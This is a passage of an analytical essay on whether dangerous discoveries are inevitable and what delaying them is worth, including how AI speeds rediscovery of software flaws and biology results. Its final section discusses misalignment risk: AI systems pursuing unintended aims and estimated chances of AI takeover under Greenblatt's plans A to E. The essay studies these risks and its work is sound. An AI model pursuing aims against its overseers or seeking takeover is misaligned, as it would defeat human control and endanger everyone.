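| OpenAI's o3, selected code | 8 | 92 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, selected code | 3 | 97 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, selected code | 0 | 100 | unknown |
| OpenAI's o3, several times as much code | 1 | 99 | 69 |

Given fifty attempts on the selected code, o3 would have had a 98 per cent chance of finding the flaw. In the larger test, it also found a different flaw that nobody had reported. Newer models are considerably better at finding such flaws.

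Heelan made the task easier by choosing which code to show. Even so, o3 reported nonexistent flaws about three times as often as it found the real one, so somebody had to check every report. Still, an organisation that keeps a software flaw secret relies on others not finding it, and searching has become easier. Older estimates that other people find between 6 and 20 per cent of secret flaws within a year are therefore probably too low now. A new estimate would have to separate rediscoveries by AI from those by people.

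Structural biology, the field with the best count of duplicated discoveries, has changed in a similar way. In November 2020 DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of many proteins from their sequences, often nearly as accurately as an experiment, but it only outlined the method. David Baker's group at the University of Washington used that outline to build its own, somewhat less accurate program, which it published in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published its full method. If a laboratory abandons a protein today, anyone who knows the sequence can get a prediction within minutes instead of waiting for a rival laboratory to grow crystals. Predictions are less reliable for some proteins and for how several fit together, so biologists still do the experiments. Both programs depended on structures that scientists had deposited in a public archive over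 decades.

### Repeating unpublished work

The best-known case of an AI system repeating a discovery comes from bacterial genetics. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies pieces of DNA that move between bacteria by packing themselves into virus particles. Identical pieces turn up in different species, although each virus can infect only a few. After years of work, his team had found that this happens because the pieces attach themselves to tails taken from various viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

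Before publishing this, the team put the question to AI co-scientist, a system Google had built on its Gemini models to propose and rank hypotheses. Within two days it produced the team's own hypothesis and ranked it first. In *AI mirrors experimental science* (2025), Penadés and his colleagues presented this as evidence that such systems can produce hypotheses worth testing.

The system had less to work out than the comparison of years with days suggests. It had a 2023 paper by the same team showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The researchers had also given it a well-posed question, and such a question had been enough for Clifford Cocks to find a method of public-key encryption in an evening. The team at Imperial had spent those years partly on establishing that the question was a good one and partly on testing the answer.

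Research groups often publish the background to a problem and the reasons it matters before they publish the solution. If a model can supply the last step, withholding only the solution protects less than it used to. A group that wanted to keep the result secret would have to withhold the question as well, as Breit's committee in effect did when it kept whole papers on fission out of the journals.

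AI can also find published results that people overlooked, as they did Patrick Matthew's account of natural selection. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, replied that these were open only in the sense that he had not known of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. This was a much smaller mathematical achievement than the announcement implied, but it means that a hazardous result in an obscure journal is less well hidden than before.

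### Similar models, similar ideas

If many people ask the same question of models trained on much the same text, they may all get the same answer. Several studies from 2025 suggest that this happens. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave standard creativity tests to a range of models and to people, and the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. In *Artificial Hivemind*, by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and almost all 1,250 were variations on "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

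Models also often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The most accurate models shared errors especially often, even when they came from different companies. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the same five problems out of six.

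None of this evidence measures scientific ideas directly. Metaphors and multiple-choice questions are very different from hypotheses about viruses, and the sixth Olympiad problem was simply the hardest, which most human contestants failed too. But if models' research ideas are similarly concentrated, people using them will find a few ideas repeatedly and miss many others. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers worth pursuing and 100 people each get one. If every answer is equally likely, they will find about 63 different answers, by the same arithmetic as Price's apples. If models give one of the same ten answers nine times out of ten, the 100 people will find all ten but only about 20 answers in total.

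A researcher who wants to withhold an idea that models often suggest has almost no chance of keeping it from others. If people use models in addition to their own thinking, unusual ideas are still at least as likely to occur to someone as they were before. But if people stop looking once a model has answered, those ideas could become harder to find than they were without AI. Developers can make a system's answers more varied, for example by having it generate many hypotheses and reject those that are too alike, though this takes more computing.

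The lag between closed and open models also limits how long a discovery made by AI can stay secret. Suppose a company's newest model makes a hazardous discovery that earlier models could not, and the company doesn't reveal it. If the quality of the model was the only obstacle, the secret lasts until anyone can download a comparable model, which recently has taken four to seven months, and someone asks it the right question. The average lag is a rough guide, as the results for Kimi K3 show, and a discovery that took an enormous amount of computing would stay out of most people's reach for longer.

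### Checking, materials and computing power

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as the condition for further progress. DeepSeek expected models to surpass people at any task with a reliable check, and considered tasks without one, such as writing, an unsolved problem. A computer can check proofs in a formal language and confirm some kinds of software flaw, but someone has to test most hypotheses in biology in a laboratory.

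Laboratory work limits how much AI can speed up discovery. If experiments take four years of a five-year project, a model that did everything else instantly would shorten the project only to four years. AI may help researchers choose experiments, so that fewer fail, but growing cells and breeding animals still take about as long as before. More people would reach the experimental stage, though, because ideas would no longer be scarce.

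Materials and equipment can be a larger obstacle than knowledge. If an AI model had existed in 1941, it could have corrected Bothe's measurement of graphite, but it would not have given Germany purer graphite. A group trying to make flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets needs the animals, a high-containment laboratory and people who have handled such viruses. Many more people could learn from a model which changes to try, but most would have no suitable laboratory.

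Tacit skill is a smaller obstacle, and probably a temporary one for work on computers. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy complained that he had to solve many undocumented problems with Google's chips by trial and error. A model that writes and runs its own code can do this trial and error itself. Tacit laboratory skill, such as knowing why a culture keeps dying, is harder to pass on in text.

Computing power limits both the training and the use of models. The amount required kept almost everyone from trying to match GPT-3, and an organisation that can run a million attempts at a problem has an advantage over one that can run a hundred. The fall in the cost of GPT-2 suggests that such an advantage can shrink quickly for a fixed level of ability. Hazardous discoveries that consist only of information, such as software flaws, therefore have the least protection, since those that someone must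 build still require uranium, a laboratory or years of experiments.

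## Does inevitability make restraint pointless?

The argument that restraint is futile has four steps: (1) people often make the same discovery independently, (2) so if one group abstains, another will make the discovery, (3) so abstaining only delays it, and (4) a delay is worth little. The last step depends on what people could do with the extra time. The first three are claims about how discovery works, and the second and third can each be false even if the step before is true. For instance, a field can have many discoveries that several teams made independently and still contain one that only a single team would make this decade.

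### Kelly's case for convergence

The American technology writer Kevin Kelly made one of the strongest popular cases for inevitability in a 2009 essay, *Progression of the Inevitable*, and later in his book *What Technology Wants*. He argues that once the supporting technologies exist, the next invention appears "as if on cue", and that if inventor X does not produce it, inventor Y will. He limits this claim to an invention's general form. Historians have listed 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, using different filaments, wires and voltages. Kelly thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable, but Edison's version, with its carbonised bamboo filament, was not.

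One of Kelly's three kinds of evidence is that some trends in technology hold steady whatever people do to shift them. His main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. But that trend held steady partly because chip makers expected it to continue and planned around it. From the 1990s, they published shared schedules so that suppliers would know what to have ready and when.

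His second kind of evidence is that ancient peoples on different continents developed technologies in much the same order without contact. This is good evidence for convergence, but it also shows how long convergence can take. The peoples of the Americas domesticated crops, built cities and worked copper and gold on their own. But when Columbus arrived in 1492, they still did not smelt iron, which people in the Middle East had been doing for more than 2,500 years. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, yet as far as archaeologists know, nobody there built a cart, probably because there were no large animals to pull one.

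The third kind is the frequency of multiples. Kelly takes Simonton's Poisson curve as a sign that inventors are interchangeable, although Simonton read the same curve as evidence against determinism. Kelly also cites the economist Adam Jaffe's study of patent disputes over nearly simultaneous inventions. In 45 per cent of the disputes, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70 per cent within a year. These figures cover only inventions already in dispute, so they can't show how many inventions have a second inventor.

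Kelly's own interviews suggest that the chance of someone else having the same idea varies a great deal. Nathan Myhrvold, whose company Intellectual Ventures produces ideas to patent, told him that other people had also come up with about 20 per cent of its ideas, as far as the company knew. Jay Walker, who ran a similar laboratory, put the figure at probably 100 per cent for tools in a crowded field such as e-commerce and about a third for games. He expected few rivals for a complex system in an unusual field. These are guesses by businessmen, but they agree with the counts across whole fields, where researchers had many rivals on a few popular problems and none on most.

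Kelly's best example comes from nuclear physics. During the Second World War, six teams, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, separately derived the four-factor formula, which physicists use to estimate whether uranium and a moderator can sustain a chain reaction. Drawing on research by Weart, the historian who reconstructed Szilard's appeal for secrecy, Kelly concludes that if one team had not found the formula, five others would have. He is surely right, since all six had read the same papers on fission before secrecy began. But only two of the teams used the formula in their experiments, and the other four treated it as mere theory. A physicist who kept the formula secret would have achieved nothing, but a government that decided not to build reactors would have ended one of very few serious efforts.

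### Which ideas people argue about

On Clancy's figures, an average idea dropped by its discoverer will more likely than not go unpublished for 20 years. But debates about restraint usually concern ideas that many people already regard as important, such as fission, airborne influenza and powerful AI, and important ideas attract more competitors. In most of these cases, the rates for ordinary papers and patents therefore underestimate the chance that someone else will make the discovery.

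The known record of restraint is also biased in the other direction, toward failures. As with secret findings, historians rarely hear of a dangerous idea that only one scientist had and then dropped. Restraint probably works best for ideas that few people are thinking about, and those cases are the least likely to become known.

### The technological completion conjecture

A defender of the futility argument can concede that rivals are often scarce and still insist that someone will eventually succeed. Bostrom (2009) gives the most careful version of this idea in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

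Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard for people ever to develop. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. Permanent restraint would be an example of the second. Using the conjecture to prove that permanent restraint is impossible would therefore be circular, because the conjecture is true only if such restraint never happens.

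He thinks it is roughly true because neglect becomes harder to sustain. People may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort" is enough. The rediscovery rate therefore rises over time. Suppose the chance of someone making a discovery is 0.1 per cent a year. If that chance never changes, it takes 693 years before the discovery is as likely as not to have been made. If the chance doubles every ten years, because instruments and knowledge improve, it takes about 56. This rising rate is the best argument for expecting long restraint to fail, and it applies directly to mirror life.

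But the conjecture doesn't specify when any discovery will be made. Bostrom allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time and place, or be replaced by a slow trickle of inventions. He also allows that funding choices can bring some capabilities sooner than others, and that people may obtain a capability without using it. Someone who accepts the conjecture can still believe that a discovery will take two centuries if the only team working on it stops. The conjecture supports the third step of the futility argument, that abstaining only delays a discovery, but not the idea that the delay will be short.

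### Whether science could have gone otherwise

Philosophers of science also disagree about whether any successful science would have arrived at much the same results as ours. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), the philosopher Ian Hacking discussed Andrew Pickering's argument, made in a history of particle physics, that physicists could have developed an equally successful theory without quarks. Most physicists find this absurd. Hacking took a position in between. He argued that once scientists have asked a definite question and can answer it, the answer doesn't depend on who they are, but nothing guarantees that they will ask that question.

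That fits cases such as Cocks's method of encryption and Planck's formula, which people found quickly once someone had given them the question. It also suggests that a scientist who withholds the answer to a question everyone is asking gains little time, while one who never raises the question, or a funder who declines to open up the subject, may gain much more. Hacking made a similar point about weapons research, which he thought could change the kinds of question scientists can ask, as well as which ones they answer.

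The French philosopher Léna Soler edited *Science as It Could Have Been* (2015), a collection on the dispute, with Emiliano Trizio and Pickering. Those who think results are inevitable often challenge their opponents to produce an alternative physics or be quiet. Their opponents reply that a real alternative would take thousands of trained people, expensive instruments and several decades, so the lack of one proves little. That reply is fair, but it leaves the claim that science could have developed differently very hard to test.

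The historian and philosopher James Cushing came closest to meeting the challenge, in a 1994 book on quantum mechanics. Louis de Broglie presented a version of the theory in 1927 in which particles always have definite positions, and David Bohm developed it fully in 1952. It predicts the same experimental results as the standard version. Cushing argued that physicists could have adopted it first if events in the 1920s had happened in a different order. Even if he is right, this kind of contingency doesn't help someone who wants to prevent a weapon, because physicists using de Broglie's version would have calculated the same energies and could have built the same bombs.

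It matters more that the timing of a discovery can depend on chance. In *Darwin Deleted* (2013), the historian Peter Bowler imagined that Darwin had drowned on the *Beagle*. He argued that people would still have accepted evolution in the nineteenth century, but through other theories, and that natural selection would have had to wait until the twentieth. Wallace thought about selection differently and had neither Darwin's standing nor his mass of evidence. Kelly argues the opposite, that someone would have found natural selection even if both men had died. His essay suggests Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who had died in 1829, but his book leaves the name out.

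No one can rerun history to test either account. But the neglect of Patrick Matthew's book suggests that publishing the idea was not enough to make it part of science. In this case the idea was probably inevitable within a few decades, but its influence was much less certain.

### Competition, and technologies that people left alone

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technologies. He was responding to the saying that technology merely opens a door and does not force anyone through it. Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group.

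Dafoe offers this as a way to reconcile two schools. Older writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology as almost a force of its own. Later sociologists studied particular inventions in detail and found people making choices, reaching many dead ends and disagreeing about what a bicycle or an aeroplane should be. Dafoe thinks the sociologists were right about the details, but that their methods explain large patterns poorly. Germany and Japan, for example, returned to their earlier paths of economic growth within about a decade of the Second World War. The rest of a system can offset an effort to change it partly, fully or more than fully.

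This argument is more about adoption than discovery. It explains why a government would copy a useful weapon once a rival has it, and why governments pay for research on weapons that rivals might get. It doesn't imply that people will develop a technology that gives its owner no advantage. The hydrogen bomb met Dafoe's condition because each superpower feared what the other could do with one, but mirror bacteria don't meet it because they would endanger their makers as much as anyone else.

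In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace collected cases in which people left valuable technologies undeveloped. Her examples include human cloning, genetic enhancement of people, geoengineering and new recreational drugs. She also cites American rules that barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In most of these cases countries abstained without a treaty because they had similar moral objections or regulators with similar habits.

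Human cloning is probably her clearest case. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, and a team in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in January 2018. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned person. Several countries have the necessary skills, so a missing precondition does not explain why, unless willingness counts as one.

These examples refute the claim that people always build whatever they can, but they are weaker evidence about technologies with a large military or commercial payoff. A vaccine does not let one country dominate another, and a country that cloned its best scientists would wait 25 years for any benefit. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in 1969 and kept to that decision while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. But the Americans had nuclear weapons to rely on and did not know the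 scale of the Soviet effort, so they felt little competitive pressure. Grace's list includes no case of lasting restraint where the technology offered a decisive advantage and there was a visible rival.

### Ten teams

Even with many rivals, whether the second step of the futility argument holds depends on how many of them abstain. For the ten teams discussed earlier, each with a 5 per cent chance of success a year, the table gives the median wait, the time by which there is a 50 per cent chance that someone has succeeded.

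| Teams still working | Chance of discovery each year | Median wait | Chance that nobody has succeeded after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1.4 years | 0.6% |
| 9 | 37% | 1.5 years | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.7 years | 8% |
| 2 | 10% | 6.8 years | 36% |
| 1 | 5% | 13.5 years | 60% |

The first team to abstain lengthens the median wait by about eight weeks. The ninth lengthens it by almost seven years, and if the tenth also abstains, nobody makes the discovery. A team therefore contributes more by abstaining when others do too, which is a good reason for teams to promise to abstain if others do. By the same reasoning, Joliot-Curie's refusal in 1939 made sense if he expected others to break the pact.

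Real teams rarely have equal chances of making a discovery. Suppose that one team has a 30 per cent chance a year and nine others have 1 per cent each. The median wait for the discovery is about a year and a half. If one of the weaker teams abstains, the wait grows by less than two weeks, but if the leader abstains, it grows to almost eight years. A leader that counts its rivals but ignores how far behind they are will underestimate how much its own restraint would delay the discovery.

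The table also assumes that abstaining leaves the other teams unchanged. If five teams shut down and their staff and money move to the remaining five, the wait may hardly lengthen. Or the remaining five may slow down, as scientists cut off by the First World War did, because they can no longer read the others' results. The rivals' speed depends partly on what the abstaining teams do next, including whether they reveal that they were close to the discovery.

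### When one team is enough

Collective restraint has a further weakness, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone but disagree about whether it would do good. In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally made a dangerous airborne virus. Most think publishing would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the work at a conference. The decision falls to whoever has the most favourable opinion of the action, and that person is the most likely to be mistaken.

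Suppose that publishing a result would do harm, which we count as a value of −1. Each of several scientists estimates the value with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. A single scientist would wrongly publish 16 per cent of the time. With five scientists, the chance that at least one publishes is 58 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. The chance rises because a larger group has more opportunities for someone to make a large error, even if no individual is more reckless.

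Belief in replaceability makes this worse. If the ten scientists disregard a harm of 1 because they expect others to publish anyway, each publishes whenever the estimate is above −1. Each then publishes half the time, so the chance that all ten hold back is about one in a thousand.

The curse is most severe when a single act is enough, as with publishing a finished result. A single dissenter is a much smaller problem while years of work remain. Suppose the ten teams, each with a 5 per cent yearly chance of making the discovery, each decide in the same way whether to continue, so that each has a 16 per cent chance of continuing. The chance that at least one continues is still 82 per cent. But on average fewer than two will, and the chance that anyone makes the discovery within ten years is 48 per cent, compared with more than 99 per cent if all ten had worked on it.

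In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited. Many laboratories could have attempted this, but the organisers of an international summit had said three years earlier that doing so would be irresponsible. His colleagues' general reluctance did not prevent the births, because the editing tool was easy to use by then and he needed only one clinic. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

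Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. The group can share its evidence and decide together. If that isn't possible, each member can reason like a careful bidder at an auction, who knows that the winner has often overestimated the prize. A member about to act alone should consider that the others, with evidence of their own, have held back. Alternatively, members can agree to follow the majority.

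A lone dissenting scientist who followed this advice would have kept quiet every time the majority was wrong, and a majority may share a bias, such as an interest in having its own work continue. If every member has a veto, the group makes the opposite error and rejects too many good ideas, because the most pessimistic member decides. Deferring makes most sense when the harm would be irreversible and the other members have examined the question independently.

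### How belief in inevitability leads to racing

Kelly says that inventors who deny technological determinism still act as if it were true. Everyone he knows who makes things is hurrying to finish before somebody else does. He takes this as support for inevitability, but people often overestimate how close their rivals are. Merton's argument from scientists' worries about priority has the same weakness.

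The belief can also help make itself true. If each of the ten teams thinks the others are close and works harder, raising its yearly chance of success from 5 to 7.5 per cent, the median wait for the discovery falls by more than five months. A historian who later counted the teams and measured the gaps between them would find a close race, and might conclude that the discovery was about to happen anyway.

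The refugee physicists who urged the British and American governments to act on the possibility of an atomic bomb in 1939 and 1940 feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the project once he learned this, and he is the only scientist known to have left it for reasons of conscience. The others had various reasons to stay, including the war with Japan. Many of them had joined because of the German threat, but the work continued without it.

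Dotson (2015), a sociologist of technology, studied how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable, and the political consequences of that belief. He connects it with "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try out new technologies without asking anyone first. If a technology is coming regardless, voters have nothing to decide. Virginia Dignum, a professor of artificial intelligence at Umeå University, discussed how to resist claims that AI is inevitable in an interview with the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs.

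Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he understood the complaint, including the charge that describing AGI (a machine as generally capable as a person) as inevitable leaves citizens unable to imagine anything else. He replied that people who want to shape history need an accurate model of what they can change, so that they don't waste effort where the system will cancel it out. That is sensible advice, but the dispute is about whether the model is accurate. Dafoe also works for one of the companies in the race, and a leading developer is badly placed to judge whether the race would continue without it because it has a strong interest in believing that it would.

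### "If I don't, someone else will"

Suppose another team would do the same work at the same time. Whether that makes it acceptable to go ahead is a moral question. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did this research, but says somebody equally able will take the job if he refuses.

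Bernard Williams had described a similar case two years earlier. George, a chemist who needs work and opposes such weapons, knows that if he turns the job down, it will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. A person who judges acts only by their results seems bound to tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning missed something important, because it treated George's convictions as one more cause to weigh, when George had built his life around them.

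Glover was less sympathetic to refusal for its own sake. He quoted Alexander Solzhenitsyn's view that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover worried that a person could use this principle to keep their own hands clean while doing nothing for the victims. But he also thought people too easily accept the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. The substitute may be less able or less willing, a refusal may influence colleagues, and many harms are the sum of small shares that each seem to make no difference. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but all the villagers go hungry.

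In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither has made him worse off, since he would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit's answer is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference on its own. If all ten teams go ahead, they are in much the same position, since each can correctly say that the other nine would have done the work without it.

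Parfit's principle is hard to apply when the others will certainly not stop. A scientist who leaves a programme of a thousand people has not prevented anything, and may have given up a chance to make it safer. But perfect replacement is less common than the excuse that someone else will do the work implies. An employer that loses its first choice hires its second, who is usually somewhat worse and gives up some other work to take the job. In the example of the equal teams, leaving still delays the result by eight weeks.

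The excuse that another team would have made the discovery anyway also applies to the discovery's benefits. If a rival team would have made it at the same time, the world would have received the benefits from that team too, so a scientist who disclaims the harm can't take credit for the cures. The remaining reason to do the work is either private gain, such as the salary or the prize, or the claim that this team would handle the discovery more safely than its rival. That claim may be true, but it implies that it matters who gets there first, and so that the team is not replaceable.

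## What a delay is worth during an AI transition

The value of a delay depends on what happens in the meantime, so it may not be as small as the futility argument concludes. If a hazardous discovery arrives three years late and nobody has prepared for it, people have had three safer years and then face the same danger. A delay is worth more if something useful happens first. A defence may already be in use when the hazard appears, as the Data Encryption Standard's protection against differential cryptanalysis was when outsiders discovered the technique. Governments may agree on rules before anyone has much to lose by them. Or scientists may learn that the danger is smaller than they feared, as biologists did with recombinant DNA.

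An AI transition is the period in which AI systems come to do most research and other skilled work. AI makes hazardous discoveries easier to repeat, so one person's silence delays them less than it used to. But each month of delay may matter more, because far more can happen in it.

### Putting the defence first

Bostrom proposed the best-known use for a delay in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He argued that even if people can't stop a technology forever, they can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the protective ones, a strategy he called differential technological development. This advice is compatible with his technological completion conjecture, which seems to leave little room for restraint, because the conjecture concerns what people will eventually be able to do and not the order in which they become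 able to do it.

In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments and funders. One technology can reduce the danger from another by making it safer to use, defending people against it, or replacing it. Clean energy is a familiar example of replacement. Governments could not easily persuade one another to leave coal in the ground, but several subsidised solar and wind power until these could compete with coal.

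Developing a defence a year sooner helps it arrive before the hazard as much as delaying the hazard by a year does. It is also easier to arrange, because one country can pay for a defence by itself, while slowing a hazard usually requires most rivals to take part. However, it is hard to tell which technologies protect people. Virologists who search for the next dangerous virus, for example, mean to prevent a pandemic, but their work could also cause one.

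The biologist Esvelt (2022) argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that searching for viruses that could cause pandemics does more harm than good. Thousands of trained people could build a virus from its published genetic sequence, but in 2022 nobody knew of a virus that would credibly start a new pandemic. Publishing the sequence of such a virus would give all those people access to it at once. Esvelt estimated that at any time there are more than a hundred times as many viruses capable of causing a pandemic as there are severe natural pandemics in a century. Any one of them therefore has a less than 1 in 100 chance of emerging naturally over a century. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody deliberately releases an identified virus, one should expect about one release in the same century. Identifying the virus would then kill about a hundred people for every person it might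 save.

The result depends on that 1 per cent, which Esvelt calls conservative but can't measure. He bases it on past cases, including that of a trained virologist who ran the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s. If the chance were instead 1 in 10,000 a year, the harm and the benefit would be about equal.

Esvelt wants a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, against the few experiments that would show that a virus can cause a pandemic. The treaty would only have to stop respectable laboratories that haven't thought about misuse, since most terrorists and hostile states can't do the experiments and nobody would believe their results. He also wants DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, and institutions to insure against catastrophes their research might cause.

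Esvelt wants to hold the knowledge back only until countries can detect any new virus early and protect the people who keep food, water and power flowing. His proposed defences include routine genetic sequencing of whatever is in samples, better respirators for essential workers, and lamps that kill germs in the air of occupied rooms. These would work against almost any virus, so nobody needs to identify a particular one to prepare, or reveal a hazard to justify a defence against it.

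He had faced the same choice. In 2013 he worked out how to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to spread an engineered trait through a whole wild species, a method called a gene drive. He told nobody until he was confident that it favoured defence. He thought it did because a gene drive takes many generations to spread, leaves an obvious mark in the genome, and can be overwritten by a second drive. His group reported its first experiment only because the overwriting had worked.

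Esvelt advises a scientist who finds a hazard with no feasible defence to stay silent and look for a safer way to achieve the original research goal. If the search succeeds, fewer people have a reason to work on the problem, so the rediscovery rate falls, which wouldn't happen through silence alone.

### When research goes ten times faster

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less. According to Forethought, the research organisation that published the work, the amount of thinking that AI systems can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration even if AI does not improve itself and computing power stops growing, provided that AI can do much of what human researchers do. That condition is the forecast's weak point, since laboratory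 work may slow progress more than they expect.

If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, policymakers will have much less time to react. The American guidelines on recombinant DNA appeared two years after scientists called for a moratorium. At ten times the pace, those two years would bring as much technological change as twenty years used to. MacAskill and Moorhouse list new weapons of mass destruction and dictatorships that rely on AI among the problems that could arrive in quick succession, each requiring decisions that are hard to reverse.

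An example shows how the same acceleration affects a hazard and its defence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone makes a hazardous discovery, so the chance that it has been made reaches 50 per cent after 6.6 years. The defence needs two years of thinking and then one year of physical work, such as testing and manufacturing. If people start on the defence now, it will be ready in three years, and there is a 27 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^3) that the hazard arrives first.

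Suppose that AI makes research ten times faster. If the hazard consists only of information, it has an even chance of arriving within about eight months. AI speeds up the defence much less, because the physical work still takes a year. With ten weeks for the thinking behind it, the defence takes 1.2 years. In that time, the people searching for the hazard can do what used to take 12 years, so the chance that the hazard arrives first is now 1 − 0.9^12, or 72 per cent.

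Delaying the hazard by about six months moves its median arrival to the date when the defence is ready, which leaves an even chance that the hazard arrives first. Returning that chance to the original 27 per cent takes a delay of nearly eleven months. The table shows how much the outcome depends on what AI does for the defence.

| What AI speeds up tenfold | Defence ready after | Chance that the hazard comes first | Delay that makes the race even | Delay that restores 27% |
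|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 years | 27% | none | none |
| The hazard and all work on the defence | 4 months | 27% | none | none |
| The hazard and the thinking behind the defence | 1.2 years | 72% | 6.5 months | 11 months |
| The hazard only | 3 years | 96% | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |

If AI speeds up everything equally, the order doesn't change, and a delay is worth no more than before. Delay gains value because AI cannot shorten the year of physical work. If research went a hundred times faster, the race would be even only after a delay of more than eleven months. If the hazard also needed a year of physical work, the acceleration would leave the odds unchanged at 19 per cent.

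The example assumes that people can slow the hazard alone. Often they could only slow AI in general, which would also delay the defence. If they return all research to its old speed for the first six months, the chance that the hazard arrives first stays at 72 per cent, because the search for the hazard and the thinking behind the defence slow down equally. If they wait ten weeks, until AI has finished the thinking, and then slow research for the first six months of physical work, the chance falls to 55 per cent. Slowing it for the whole year of physical work brings the chance back to 27 per cent. A general pause is worth most while people are waiting for something that AI can't speed up.

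A country can also build factories or stockpile equipment before it needs the defence. Doing half the physical work in advance helps as much as delaying the hazard by six months, and requires no one else's consent.

### What lead time might be worth in AI development

Many AI researchers worry most about AI itself. They fear that developers will build systems that are more capable than people and pursue aims nobody intended. The defence is alignment, research on how to control such systems and give them the intended aims.

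In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to estimate how much time safety research could get under plans that require different amounts of political will. In Plan A, governments cooperate internationally and gain about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the American government secures a lead of one to three years over its rivals. In Plan C, the leading company slows down on its own and uses up its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, even that company is largely unwilling to slow down, and a small team does what it can with limited computing power. Plan E assumes even less political will.

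Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems take over at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. The difference can't all be due to time, because a world that can agree on a ten-year slowdown would also spend more on safety and listen more to its safety researchers. Even a short delay would go better there. If half of the difference comes from the extra time, ten years would lower the risk by 34 percentage points, or about 3.4 points a year on average. These are one researcher's guesses, and others in the field would give very different ones.

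In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts about AI, published *AI 2040*, a detailed version of the most ambitious plan. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this but does not predict that it will happen.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down so that the world is ready. They therefore accept most of the case for inevitability but reject its conclusion that restraint is pointless.

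*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the proposal, lists its four principles. The two governments would forbid the rapid acceleration that could come from AI systems doing AI research. The large data centres that train the most advanced models would publish their methods. Several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of ability. If the agreement broke down, the countries could undo the progress by destroying the computing power added since the agreement began, for example through switches that the rival controls.

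Szilard wanted to gain time by keeping results secret, but this proposal would publish them. It would cause delay by limiting computing power and automated research, so it doesn't depend on preventing rediscovery. Publication also lets outsiders check the safety work and makes cheating easier to notice. But if the limits fail, every rival will already know the latest methods.

thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a long post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the responses. The journalist Timothy Lee found the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't believe that superintelligence implies near-omnipotence. People who think superintelligence is far away have good reason to reject the plan, as Mowshowitz agrees, since they would be paying for time they don't need.

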